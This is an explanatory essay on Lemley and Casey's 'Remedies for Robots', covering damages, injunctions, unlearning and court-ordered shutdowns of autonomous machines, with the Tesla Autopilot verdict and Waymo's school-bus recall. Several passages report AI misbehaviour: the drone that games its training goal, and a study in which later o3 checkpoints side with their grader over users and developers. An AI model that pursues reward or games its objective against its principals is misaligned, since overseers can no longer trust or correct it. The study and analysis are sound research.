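# Lemley and Casey's "Remedies for Robots" and liability for autonomous machines

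## What the article asks, and the law it starts from

*Remedies for Robots* (2019), an article by Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey in the *University of Chicago Law Review*, examines what a court can usefully do once a machine that learns its own behaviour has harmed someone. Lemley and Casey start at the point where someone has won the case and the judge has to decide what remedy to give them. Most legal writing on robots is about the earlier question of who should be liable.

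Their opening example is a self-flying drone. Engineers were training it to stay inside a circle and head for the centre, and for a while it got better at this. Then, whenever it came near the edge, it began to turn away from the centre and leave the circle altogether. The engineers puzzled over this for a long time before they saw the cause. Each time the drone had strayed outside during tests, they had switched it off and someone had carried it back in. As far as the training could show, leaving the circle was an excellent way of getting closer to the middle. The drone had followed its instructions exactly, and the instructions had failed to capture what the engineers wanted. (The story comes from a talk at a Stanford conference in 2014. The authors believe nobody had printed it before, so it rests on their retelling.)

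Nobody was hurt, but suppose the drone had hit a bystander on its way out. It is easy to imagine the engineers' company paying the hospital bill. It is much less clear what it would mean to punish the drone or order it not to do the same again. If the engineers had taken every reasonable care, it is even less clear whose conduct the punishment should change.

Lemley holds a chair at Stanford Law School and was also a partner at the law firm Durie Tangri when the article appeared. Some of the article's remarks on what plaintiffs really want come from his decades of litigating. Casey was a lecturer at the same school and a legal fellow at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research, which may be why so many of the examples involve cars. Stanford Law School's *Scholarship and Publications* page dates the working paper to July 2018, four months after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian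 in Tempe, Arizona.

"Remedies for Robots" leaves out two large bodies of law: substantive tort law, which decides who is liable for an injury, and criminal law, which has stricter standards of proof. The first omission matters a good deal for readers interested in deployers, the people or companies that put a machine to use, whether or not they built it. Lemley and Casey usually call them owners, operators or users, and propose no rule for when they are liable. The analysis has implications for deployers, but readers have to work them out for themselves.

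### What a court can give the winner

A remedy is whatever a court can do for someone who has suffered a wrong or faces one. Lemley and Casey sum up the law of remedies with the question "What do I get when I win?" Much the same principles apply across different areas of law, whether the case involves a car crash or a stolen trade secret.

Part of the answer is compensatory damages, which are money meant to put the injured person where they would have been without the wrong. The remedies scholar Douglas Laycock calls this the plaintiff's "rightful position". If a careless driver does $3,000 of damage to a fence, the driver owes $3,000. The aim is the same for pain or a lost leg, but it is harder to meet.

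The other part is prevention. A court can issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, and can punish disobedience as contempt of court. It can also prevent wrongs indirectly, by making them unprofitable. The aim is then to put the defendant in its rightful position, no better off than if the wrong had never happened. Courts usually do this through disgorgement, an order to give up the gains from a wrong regardless of what the victim lost. If a publisher copied a book, earned $50,000 from it and cost the copyright owner $10,000 in sales, compensation would be $10,000 and disgorgement would be $50,000. The owner would keep the extra $40,000, because courts would rather the owner had it than the copier. Punitive damages also go beyond compensation, but their purpose is to punish and deter, and courts reserve them for especially bad conduct.

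The American Law Institute is still drafting a restatement of tort remedies, a summary of the law meant to guide judges. Laycock is one of the two lead drafters. The institute's members approved the section on injunctions, *Tentative Draft No. 4*, in 2025.

### The liability rules behind the remedies

No remedy follows unless someone is liable, so even an article that sets liability aside depends on it. Under negligence, the ordinary rule for accidents, a person pays only for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), a primer for members of the US Congress, divides the claim into four parts: the defendant owed the plaintiff a duty, the defendant breached it, the plaintiff suffered an injury that the law recognises, and the breach caused that injury. The causal link must also be reasonably direct, and defendants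 are typically liable only for injuries they could have anticipated. That last condition is hard to apply to machines that people value partly because they do things nobody anticipated.

How much care is reasonable? The best-known answer comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and went down after dumping her cargo of flour. Her attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours. Had he been aboard he could have called for help, and two nearby tugs could have kept her afloat. In the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), Judge Learned Hand wrote that an owner's duty depends on three things: the probability *P* that the barge breaks away, the gravity *L* of the injury if she does, and the burden *B* of adequate precautions. Omitting a precaution is negligent when

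*B* < *P* × *L*.

For example, if there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $200,000 loss, *P* × *L* is $200, so it is negligent to leave out a precaution that costs $100 but not one that costs $300. If the accident happens without the $300 precaution, the victim bears the loss. Hand himself put no figures into the formula. He held only that it was fair to expect an attendant aboard during working hours in daylight, and he left the barge's owner to bear a third of the loss from the sinking.

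(Readers who go to the article should know that it once states the test the wrong way round. Lemley and Casey write that a robot with accurate cost estimates would do harm only when *B* is less than *PL*, which is exactly when the formula condemns the harm.)

Under strict liability, whoever causes the harm pays for it, even if they took reasonable care. The most familiar example is product liability, which lets a person injured by a defective product recover from its commercial seller without showing that the seller was careless. It is less strict than it sounds, because the plaintiff still has to prove a defect, and when the complaint is about a product's design, courts may weigh its risks against its usefulness, much as Hand's test does. Finally, vicarious liability makes one party liable for another's wrong. An employer is liable when an employee on company business negligently crashes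 the company car, but ordinarily not when the employee was acting outside the job.

### What counts as a robot, and why it surprises people

Lemley and Casey define a robot as any hardware or software system that behaves intelligently, including factory arms and chatbots. With some hesitation, they also include COMPAS, a statistical tool that predicts criminal behaviour, because journalists and academics already call such tools AI. Ryan Calo, another legal scholar, had reserved the word's fullest sense for physical objects that can act on the world, but Lemley and Casey think that distinction is outdated. In a companion paper, *You Might Be a Robot* (2019), they give up on a general definition and advise courts to identify robots case by case. The article's broad definition suits a survey, but it covers both cars and regression formulas, and a remedy that works for a car may not work for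 a formula.

These systems are hard to predict because of how engineers build them. For most of the field's history, programmers wrote the rules by hand. A program with the rule that every dog has four legs is easy to understand, but it fails when a dog has lost one. In machine learning, engineers instead specify a goal and supply examples for the system to practise on. The system tries things more or less at random, receives positive feedback when it gets closer to the goal, and adjusts its own algorithm accordingly. This method can handle city streets, where nobody could list every case in advance. But engineers give up some control because no person wrote the resulting rules, and the system may be hard to predict and debug, and sometimes impossible to understand. The drone's engineers chose a sensible goal but overlooked that the system was also learning from their own walks across the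 field.

"Remedies for Robots" describes the technology as it stood in 2019. Its examples are self-driving test cars, game-playing programs, risk scores and voice assistants. It cites a forecast that Waymo's cars would be capable of a million trips a day in 2020, a capacity they did not reach that year. Language models that carry out long tasks for their users came later.

### Six kinds of harm

Some harm comes from machines that work as they should. A self-driving car with flawless software still needs room to stop, so it will hit someone who steps out too close in front of it. Lemley and Casey call such harms unavoidable, and note that demanding that all of them be eliminated amounts to demanding a ban on the product.

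A deliberate least-cost harm occurs when the machine has time to react but every option carries some danger. The best-known example is the trolley problem, in which an observer can divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. Lemley and Casey expect such stark choices to be rare. They worry more about how much room a self-driving car leaves for cyclists on one side and for cars on the other. A car makes choices like this thousands of times a day, and a small bias in one direction, repeated across a fleet, will determine who gets hurt.

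Defect-driven harms are the traditional kind, caused by a bug, a broken part or too little precaution in the design. A lawsuit filed in 2017 alleged that a robot in a Michigan car-parts factory left its own section, entered a technician's work area and crushed her head. If this happened as alleged, most people would readily call it a defect. The category gets harder to apply as machines improve. For example, it is unclear whether a self-driving car is defective if it brakes faster than any human driver but more slowly than rival cars.

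Misuse harms occur when people use a working machine for bad ends or in ways its maker did not expect. In 2016 Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot that updated itself from its conversations with users. Within hours, hundreds of users were sending it racist and misogynistic remarks, and Tay soon began producing its own. Microsoft shut it down after sixteen hours and blamed a coordinated effort. Lemley and Casey see no reason to think Tay's design was defective, though they concede in a footnote that failing to plan for such an attack might count as a defect. The concession seems right, because some people will want to corrupt a bot that learns from strangers on the internet.

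There are also harms that the designers did not foresee. The main example is a medical project from the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the rest as outpatients. One of the systems tested learned that patients with a history of asthma were at lower risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatics with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that used the prediction to decide whom to admit would have sent home the people who most needed treatment.

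The researchers caught this because the system produced rules that a person could read. Their most accurate models, neural networks, produced no such rules. On one data set, the networks scored 0.86 on a standard measure of how well a model ranks patients by risk (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect), against 0.77 for a simpler statistical method. The team still chose the simpler method for real patients, so the example is a near miss. Caruana and colleagues report that they knew how to repair the asthma error in the networks but worried because they didn't know what else the networks had learned. The choice gave up a good deal of accuracy on that data set and only about 0.02 on another, but the team at least had a readable alternative, which designers of later systems have often lacked.

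Systemic harms affect whole groups of people. A *Consumer Reports* study of two billion car-insurance quotes found that insurers gave credit scores so much weight that perfect drivers with poor credit often paid substantially more than terrible drivers with good credit. Higher premiums can push a poor household further into debt, which lowers its credit score and raises the next premium.

Lemley and Casey's later argument depends on which of these six harms involve fault, though they do not sort them that way, because an injured person cannot recover in negligence when everyone took reasonable care. Unavoidable harms are nobody's fault by definition. A least-cost harm is also nobody's fault if the designers weighed the risks properly, since they left out no precaution worth its cost. Some unforeseen harms are blameless because nobody could have predicted them, but others were missed because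 of inadequate testing, and somebody may well have been careless. In a misuse case, the maker and the deployer can both be innocent, even if the people misusing the machine are not. An insurer can cause a systemic harm even when it handles accurate data with care. Only defects fit easily within the liability rules that courts already have, and even then a bug can survive careful testing.

Lemley and Casey draw three preliminary conclusions. Compensation is the easiest remedy to apply to robots, because it is based on the victim's loss, though courts should focus less on moral blame and more on making those behind a machine bear the costs it imposes on others (cost internalisation). Punishment suits robots poorly, because a penalty affects a robot's behaviour only as far as its code takes the penalty into account, so courts should prefer sanctions based on the actual cost of the harm. Courts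 should be very cautious with injunctions, because ordering a robot to behave differently means ordering someone to redesign it, and they should rarely order a permanent shutdown of every copy.

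## Can damages and punishment deter a machine?

A driver at a junction can consider the risk of losing their licence, but a penalty factors into a machine's decisions only if its code includes one. Lemley and Casey base most of their argument against punishing robots on this difference, which they illustrate with a traffic light.

### A red light as a ban or a price

Under what Lemley and Casey call the normative view, a red light forbids drivers to cross, and the fine is second best because the police cannot stand at every junction and stop people. Under the economic view, the light signals a small chance of a modest fine and a somewhat higher chance of a crash, and drivers may cross if they think it is worth the risk.

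People rarely have to choose between these views, because they stop at a red light partly to avoid the fine and partly because they think they ought to. But programmers do have to choose, because according to Lemley and Casey, code can express a prohibition only as an IF-THEN rule (if the light is red, the car does not enter the junction) or as a weight, a number that counts against an action when the system compares its options. The rule works like an injunction, and the weight like liability for damages.

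Suppose the fine for crossing is $200 and the police catch one offender in twenty, so the expected fine is $10. If crossing also adds a one-in-10,000 chance of a $300,000 crash, that adds an expected cost of $30. A car that decides by numerical weights will cross whenever the time saved counts for more than $40 in its calculations. In 1897 Oliver Wendell Holmes, later a Supreme Court justice, advised anyone who wanted to know the law to look at it as a "bad man" would, caring only about the material consequences. Few people behave that way all the time, but Lemley and Casey think most robots will because of how engineers build them.

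Bans have a different weakness. Drivers know that "don't run a red light" has an exception for getting out of the way of an oncoming truck, but an IF-THEN rule has only the exceptions that somebody thought to write down. Engineers could instead give running a red light an infinite weight. Lemley and Casey treat this as equivalent to a ban, but it creates a problem they don't mention. Infinity multiplied by any probability above zero is still infinity, so if a car can't rule out skidding through a light on ice, it rates every route with a traffic light as infinitely bad and can't choose among them. A finite weight avoids this problem, but it lets the car run a red light whenever the expected benefit is large enough.

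### Rules stated in words

It was reasonable in 2019 to think that these were the only two options, but language models have since made it possible to give a machine a rule in ordinary English. A model trained on a vast amount of human writing can often supply the unstated exceptions. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to obey the law and refuse when users tell them to break it. Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, which *THE Journal* reported on in September 2026, has a similar aim for the company's models. It requires a model to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

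If this works, it removes many of the problems with bans. But developers train these models by scoring what they do, so a model may learn to follow the rule or just to do whatever scores well. Its behavior will look the same either way until following the rule no longer earns the best score.

Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, arranged such a disagreement in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (July 2026). They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run, in which a grader scores the model's attempts, and taught each version that the grader favored one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. This is fairly close to Holmes's bad man, with the grader in place of the court. The run included no safety training, so the result shows which way the training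 pushes, not how a finished product behaves.

Language models therefore weaken the claim that code must treat law as either an absolute rule or a price. They give much less support to the idea that punishment can deter a machine. A model that follows rules because they are rules doesn't need a threat, and a model that pursues reward will respond to a penalty only if the penalty becomes part of its training or instructions.

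### Why harm is hard to price

If the law is a price, somebody has to set it and get it into the machine. Lemley and Casey see three obstacles.

The law can influence a machine only through the people behind it. Losing money has no effect on a parole program built to minimise reoffending, so a court has to make those people pay and hope that they change the program's weights. They will do so only if they expect to pay. When one company designs a system, another trains it and a third uses it, each may assume that another will be held liable. Within each company, programmers may also resent the legal department's interference, and the sales and service teams may have conflicting targets. The problem is worse for deployers, who often can't change the weights at all, but a deployer who expects to pay can still use the machine less, supervise it more closely or buy a different one.

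The next obstacle is setting the price. Somebody has to list in advance what could go wrong, decide which harms to ban and which to permit at a cost, estimate how likely each one is, and put a dollar figure on it. Tort law mostly avoids this work by waiting for the accident and asking a jury. A machine that weighs harms beforehand needs a forecast of what juries will award, and past awards are a poor guide. Estimates of the value of a life range from $70,000 to $16.3 million worldwide, according to a legal ethics textbook that Lemley and Casey quote. US federal agencies generally use $6 million to $9 million, while court awards for wrongful death are typically a fraction of that. Suppose that fitting a better sensor across a fleet costs $4 million and will prevent one death. Hand's test for negligence requires the sensor if the life is valued at the agencies' figures, but a company that expects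 to pay $2 million for the death, and considers only liability, will leave it out.

Even if damages are set correctly, commercial pressures also influence how a company designs its machines. If a company announces that its cars will sacrifice the driver to save a pedestrian, people may not buy them, and the lost sales could far exceed any damages. On the other hand, bad publicity when cars hit children gives the company a reason to protect pedestrians. A company may also decide that being first into a market is worth some injuries.

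None of this is unique to robots, as Lemley and Casey admit. People also care about things other than money, and companies that make ladders have sales departments too. Robots differ because their code can be changed. The article quotes Peter Asaro, who writes about the ethics of robotics, for the view that punishing a machine and fixing it are essentially the same. Both change the machine's objective, though punishment does so more clumsily.

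### Multiplying the penalty

Courts deal only with wrongs that come to light. A parole program that unfairly marks down black prisoners could run for years before anyone noticed, and its maker might prefer that nobody did. The standard answer in economics, which goes back to Gary Becker's work in the 1960s, is to raise the penalty as the chance of detection falls. If a wrong does harm *H* and the chance of detection is *q*, the penalty *D* should be

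*D* = *H* / *q*.

If courts detect a $100,000 harm one time in four, the penalty is $400,000. The company then expects to pay a quarter of that, or $100,000, which equals the harm it causes. It has a reason to buy any precaution that prevents the harm for less than $100,000, but not a more expensive one. If detection is certain, however, the same penalty over-deters, because the company will spend up to $400,000 to prevent $100,000 of harm, or will withdraw a product that was worth having.

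The penalty is correct only if the estimate of *q* is correct. If the true rate is one in two, a $400,000 penalty makes the company expect to pay $200,000, twice the harm. If it is one in ten, the company expects to pay only $40,000. Courts will seldom know the true rate, especially for a new technology, because nobody has counted the wrongs that went undetected.

Lemley and Casey at first welcome such multipliers for robots. Punishing a few wrongdoers very harshly seems unfair when they are people. A one-in-ten chance of ten years in prison may deter as well as the certainty of one year, but it is harsh on the person who serves the ten years. Few would worry about fairness between robots, and robots are better than people at the arithmetic. Later, when discussing what courts should do, Lemley and Casey reject awards above cost. They argue that a robot that has calculated its costs accurately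 will make bad decisions if it must also allow for punitive damages. If compensation is too low, they think courts should raise it rather than use multipliers.

These two positions conflict. Raising compensation helps when a plaintiff wins but gets too little, for example because a statute caps the award. It does nothing for the three in four victims who never found out what had happened to them. The later position is right about car crashes, which people notice, but wrong about harms that stay hidden. An award of $400,000 is four times one victim's loss because it equals the combined losses of all four. Courts could apply both of the article's arguments by multiplying an award only where there is evidence that similar harms go undetected.

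Disgorgement has a related weakness. Lemley and Casey suggest that losing the entire gain may deter people better than paying a larger sum in compensation. A profit-maximising program has no such reaction. If the publisher who earned $50,000 by copying a book is caught half the time and gives up only the profits, copying still earns an average of $25,000. Disgorgement will therefore deter such a program only if courts catch it every time. One practical advantage is that a court can add up the gains afterwards, without needing a forecast. That makes disgorgement useful against theft of trade secrets, for example, but not against accidents. A self-driving car earns nothing by hitting a pedestrian, and nobody wants its maker to hand over everything earned from driving.

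### Juries and the value of a life

Lemley and Casey argue that before a robot can weigh the risk of killing someone, the company behind it has to decide what a death costs and write the figure down. Plaintiffs' lawyers can then obtain the figure before trial and show it to a jury. Juries have reacted badly to such figures before. The article's example is the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car that became notorious for internal memos that seemed to weigh lives against business considerations.

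Punitive damages can create a loop. Suppose a company prices a death at $8 million, as a federal agency might. A jury sees the figure, finds it callous and adds punitive damages. The company must now add the risk of punitive damages to its price, which raises it above the real cost of the harm. The next jury sees another cold calculation and punishes that too. Lemley and Casey propose taking some of these decisions away from juries, or at least closely limiting what juries can award and why.

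Companies have an easier way to avoid punishment, which is never to write down the value they place on a life. If a system learns from millions of examples of good driving, its behavior may imply a value for a pedestrian's life without any memo stating it. If juries punish explicit figures, they give companies a reason to prefer designs that nobody can interpret, which makes it harder to check how a machine treats the people around it.

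### Punishment for the victim's sake

Victims may want punishment for reasons other than deterrence. Mulligan (2018), in *Revenge against Robots*, imagines a society in which a fund promptly pays anyone injured by a car as much as a court would have awarded. The driver who caused the injury goes unpunished and may never think about it again. Many people would still feel that something was missing. Mulligan calls it satisfaction, meaning the restoration of the balance of power and standing between the wrongdoer and the victim, and revenge is one way to get it. Because people get angry with machines themselves, as the American who shot down a drone over his house evidently did, Mulligan argues that satisfaction may require punishing the machine.

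Lemley and Casey accept that this benefit may be real but think it wasteful to pursue. They compare punishing a robot to kicking a puppy that can't understand why it is being hurt.

Mulligan's evidence gives them some support. She cites one psychological study in which revenge satisfied people when its targets recognised that they were suffering for what they had done, and another which found that revenge can keep people thinking about the wrong. Today's self-driving cars presumably can't recognise why they are being punished. But Mulligan also describes other sources of satisfaction, such as telling one's story in court, an apology or a public judgment. The singer Taylor Swift, for example, sued over a groping and won a symbolic $1. Victims can get all of these kinds of satisfaction from the company behind a machine, without weakening deterrence much. Mulligan's argument therefore supports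 giving victims a hearing more strongly than it supports smashing robots. It also counts against the article's suggestion that robot injuries might move out of the courts and into a compensation scheme, which would closely resemble Mulligan's imaginary fund.

Ryan Abbott and Alex Sarch, in *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (2019), consider convicting an AI of a crime. They find the idea more coherent than it sounds, and accept that a conviction could express condemnation on the victim's behalf. They still advise against it, because changes to civil liability and to the criminal law that applies to people could achieve most of the same results with less disruption.

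### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on, when he bent down to look for a dropped phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami held Tesla 33% responsible, as Insurance Journal (2026) reports, and McGee, who had already settled, bore the other 67%.

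The jury put total compensatory damages at about $129 million. Tesla's share was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla alone, bringing its total to about $243 million.

Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which supports Tesla in the case, still listed the appeal as pending in August, and the court does not appear to have ruled since. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to throw out the judgment, or at least cut the punitive award to three times the "net" compensatory damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The word "net" matters because the punitive award is nearly five times Tesla's own share of the compensation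 but only about one and a half times the full $129 million.

The Chamber's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other trade groups, argues that verdicts like the one against Tesla over-deter, because makers who fear them will leave new features out. It contends that the jury punished Tesla for fitting one safety technology without three others: limits on where Autopilot would work, a camera to check that the driver was watching, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The braking system might have stopped the car for hazards that weren't there. According to the brief, McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. Electrek, a trade site often critical of Tesla, replies that jurors were comparing what the company had said about Autopilot with what the system could do. A 2016 Tesla video said the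 person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", as Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* notes.

Becker's formula gives a rough check on the size of the award. The total against Tesla is about 5.7 times the company's share of the compensation, which would be the right multiple if courts caught such wrongs a little less than one time in five. The multiple looks far too high if the wrong to be caught is the crash itself, since nobody overlooks a fatal crash on a public road. Some multiplier is defensible because the maker's part in a crash is easier to miss, though there is no sign that the jury reasoned this way. The trial judge sanctioned Tesla for "willful" violations after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the plaintiffs did not exist.

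The verdict does show that a jury may punish a maker heavily even when it blames a human driver for most of the crash. It also suggests that juries are as hard to forecast as Lemley and Casey fear. The plaintiffs had offered to settle for $60 million, Fortune (2025) reports, and Tesla refused and lost four times as much. (Tesla may have had other reasons to refuse, such as not wanting to encourage more claims.)

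*Benavides* provides very little evidence about the Pinto loop, because the dispute was about missing safeguards and marketing, not a memo that put a price on a life. One verdict also cannot show which facts moved the jurors. An earlier jury had cleared Tesla in a case where the driver had been drinking, while the victims in *Benavides* were bystanders. Either difference could explain the change in outcome, as could the marketing evidence. Unlike a trial, an experiment with mock jurors can vary one fact at a time. The disputes that reach a jury are also an unusual sample, since courts dismissed many similar claims against Tesla and the company settled others.

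## Can a court order a machine to change or shut down?

If a penalty affects a machine only when somebody writes it into the code, a court might do better to order a change to the code. Lemley and Casey see the appeal of such an order, because people and companies often resist injunctions even when the penalties are severe, whereas a machine runs whatever instructions it has. Once an engineer has translated "do not exceed the speed limit" into code, every car with that code will stay within the limit.

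This is an advantage only if the order is a good one. Like the coded ban on running red lights, an injunction turned into code has only the exceptions somebody wrote into it. A ban on crossing a double yellow line needs exceptions for avoiding children, adults and perhaps dogs, but probably not squirrels, because a head-on collision is worse than hitting a squirrel. The practical way to code these exceptions is to give each outcome a weight, so the court is back to putting a value on each one, which the injunction was supposed to avoid.

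Models that follow rules stated in words can infer many of these exceptions. But the order was attractive because the machine was certain to obey it, and that is no longer certain if the machine decides when the order doesn't apply.

A judge can also order the right goal but fail to foresee a bad way of reaching it. The engineers who trained the drone missed what it was learning, and a judge would know less about the system than they did. US courts have also usually been reluctant to design products. In the antitrust litigation against Microsoft, for example, an appeals court deferred to the company's claims that it had improved its product because the court did not want to get involved in design decisions.

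### Who can change the code

The defendant will usually be the machine's owner, such as a police department that used a discriminatory program. Most owners can't rewrite the program and may have no legal right to. The vendor can, but an injunction generally binds only the parties, the people who work for them and anyone who knowingly helps them disobey. So a court may only be able to order the owner to ask the vendor for a change, or to stop using the machine until the machine complies.

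Lemley and Casey present this as a limit on injunctions, but an order to stop using a machine is often the right one for a deployer. A police department can stop using a program immediately without understanding how it works, and the lost sale gives the vendor a reason to fix the problem.

Suppose the maker is also in court, and the judge orders it to stop a parole program from taking race into account. If race was written into the formula, a programmer can take it out. If the program learned from past cases, it may have found a substitute, such as the street where someone grew up in a segregated town. Some substitutes are legitimate. If poverty explains a difference in crime rates, a program that looks at poverty instead of race may have solved the problem. Telling an acceptable variable from a stand-in for race is hard in a system that nobody can read, and Lemley and Casey warned in 2019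 that making such a system "unlearn" something might not be possible.

Lemley returned to the question as one of more than thirty co-authors of *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), a paper on generative models, which produce text or images. They explain that nobody can find and delete one item in a trained model as they would in a database. The reliable method is to delete the item from the training data and train a new model, which is often too expensive for the largest models. Even then, the new model may produce what the court wanted removed. A company could remove every copyrighted picture of Spiderman from the training data and still end up with a model that can draw something like him, because models generalise from the rest of their training data. The alternative is to leave the model unchanged and filter its output, but filters fail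 to catch some of the material they are meant to block.

A judge therefore has to choose between ordering a company to remove the plaintiff's photographs from the model and ordering it to stop producing pictures that look like the plaintiff. These orders require different work, and a company can fully comply with either one while failing at the other. Neither kind of order would help much with the parole program, because retraining it without a column for race would leave the street names in the data.

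### When the cure is worse

Even a feasible change can do more harm than the original wrong. If a court orders that self-driving cars never hit pedestrians, it in effect requires the cars' software to put avoiding such collisions above every other goal. The cars may then avoid ordinary streets altogether and crowd onto freeways.

The article's best example concerns sex and reoffending. Men commit many more crimes than women and are more likely to reoffend. A court that found a risk program using sex as a factor would probably forbid that use, since treating defendants differently by sex looks like an obvious constitutional violation. Suppose that 80 men and 20 women have otherwise identical records, and that 40% of the men and 20% of the women will reoffend, or 36 people in total. A program that can't consider sex will give everybody a risk of 36%. That is slightly too low for the men and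 nearly double the true figure for the women, so some women will stay in jail because men reoffend more often.

Lemley and Casey accept that a court might order this anyway, because the Constitution may require equal treatment even if that reduces accuracy. Before the court decides, they want it to know how much accuracy would be lost. They also want courts to ask what will replace the machine. If a judge switches off a flawed program for predicting crime, the police will go back to relying on individual officers' instincts, and some of those officers are biased.

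### Why a judge can't just say "obey the law"

Rule 65(d) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires an injunction to state its terms specifically and to describe in reasonable detail what the defendant must or must not do. A court therefore can't easily avoid giving bad instructions by ordering the company to comply with the law and letting its engineers work out how. An appeals court once struck down an injunction that simply told a railway not to violate Title VII, the federal law against employment discrimination.

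A judge who wants cars to stop hitting children therefore has to be more exact. Lemley and Casey's example is an order to stop the car whenever the likelihood that a pedestrian is about to enter the intersection exceeds 0.2 percent. With such an order, the company knows what to program, and if the car logs its estimates, a court can check whether the car stopped when required.

But the order doesn't specify whose estimate counts. If it is the car's own, a car that badly underestimates the danger can run people over and still comply. The order also doesn't define "imminently" or specify whether the car should brake hard with a truck close behind it. A car that passes 1,000 pedestrians in a day, each with a 0.19 percent chance of stepping out, need not stop for any of them, though on average about two will step out.

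Under Hand's test, a threshold of 0.2 percent is correct only if the expected harm from driving on when a pedestrian does step out is 500 times the cost of an unnecessary stop. If an unnecessary stop costs $2 in delay and added risk of being hit from behind, the judge has valued that harm at $1,000, probably without knowing it.

The problem is less severe when the underlying law is precise. An order not to pass a school bus while its red lights are flashing repeats a traffic law, but it also describes a specific act, so it should satisfy Rule 65(d) much more easily than an order not to discriminate. Judges need figures like 0.2 percent mainly when the law sets a broad standard such as reasonable care.

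Companies, like machines, can follow an order literally, and some do when it benefits them. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law halts dangerous technologies, describes what Apple did after a court ordered it to let apps link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission on the purchases and added a warning screen that the court found was designed to deter users. The court held Apple in contempt, and an appeals court agreed. In June 2026 the Supreme Court took up the question of whether a company can be in contempt for violating the "spirit" of an injunction that doesn't mention what it did. If the answer is no, judges who write orders about software will have to anticipate even more of the ways a company might get around them.

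### Ordering results, and Waymo's school buses

Lemley and Casey suggest three ways to make these orders safer. Courts should order a result and leave the code to the company. They should allow time for testing, because rushed code is often bad. They should also use remote updates, which can change machines that customers already own, whereas an injunction against an ordinary product usually affects only future sales. Regulators already rely on such updates. Perez notes that Tesla's 2023 recall of about two million cars over its Autosteer feature was a software update that added warnings and restrictions without taking any cars off the road.

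Ordering a result brings back the difficulty with Rule 65(d), as Lemley and Casey acknowledge. A judge could avoid this by ordering the company to pass a test. The order could require a car to stay stopped in, say, 1,000 staged encounters with a school bus before the company puts it back on the road. Such an order would be specific, and it would let the company's engineers decide how to meet it.

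Waymo's experience with real school buses suggests why such a test might be needed. Nobody had to sue, but conditions were about as favourable to a software remedy as they are likely to be, since Waymo develops the software, runs the cars and can update the whole fleet, and the traffic rule is clear. After reports that its robotaxis were passing stopped buses, the company recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 and said it had finished installing the fix in mid-November. In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal car-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened afterwards, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 violations, including one in which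 a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

The fix didn't end the problem, but it may have reduced it. NHTSA says most of the incidents it counted came after the fix, but it has not published the total, and the period after the fix was probably much longer than the period before it. If there were 10 incidents in the three months before the fix and 15 in the nine months after, most would have come after it even though the monthly rate had halved. Waymo says it has had no citations since March, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), and NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

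Even so, the episode supports Lemley and Casey's preference for ordering results. If a court had ordered Waymo to install new software, the company could have truthfully reported that it had complied in November 2025. If the court had ordered the cars to stop passing school buses, it would have had grounds to call the company back to court. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reported on 30 November 2026 that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

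### The robot death penalty

Sometimes no change to the code will help, either because nobody understands how the machine works or because the harm is inseparable from its programming. For these cases Lemley and Casey propose the robot death penalty, a court-ordered permanent shutdown. They think courts can probably already impose it over an owner's objections, since courts can order the killing of pets that repeatedly attack people.

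If a robot caused harm because of its code, the shutdown has to cover every robot running that code, since the others are just as dangerous. Destroying only the one that hurt somebody would only be revenge. If the cause was a manufacturing fault in a single robot or batch, the rest can keep running. When the robots in a fleet pool what they learn, the court would have to shut down the whole fleet unless engineers could isolate the faulty input.

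Lemley and Casey want court-ordered shutdowns to be rare because they are so drastic. Shutting down a machine that has learned something unusual destroys the good along with the bad. They would require strong evidence that the machine does more harm than good and that no milder remedy would work. Elsewhere in the article, though, they raise the possibility of shutting down the worst 10 percent of robots in each category every year. The stricter test is better, because the yearly rule would make shutdowns routine and could remove machines that are safer than any human just because other robots in their category are even safer.

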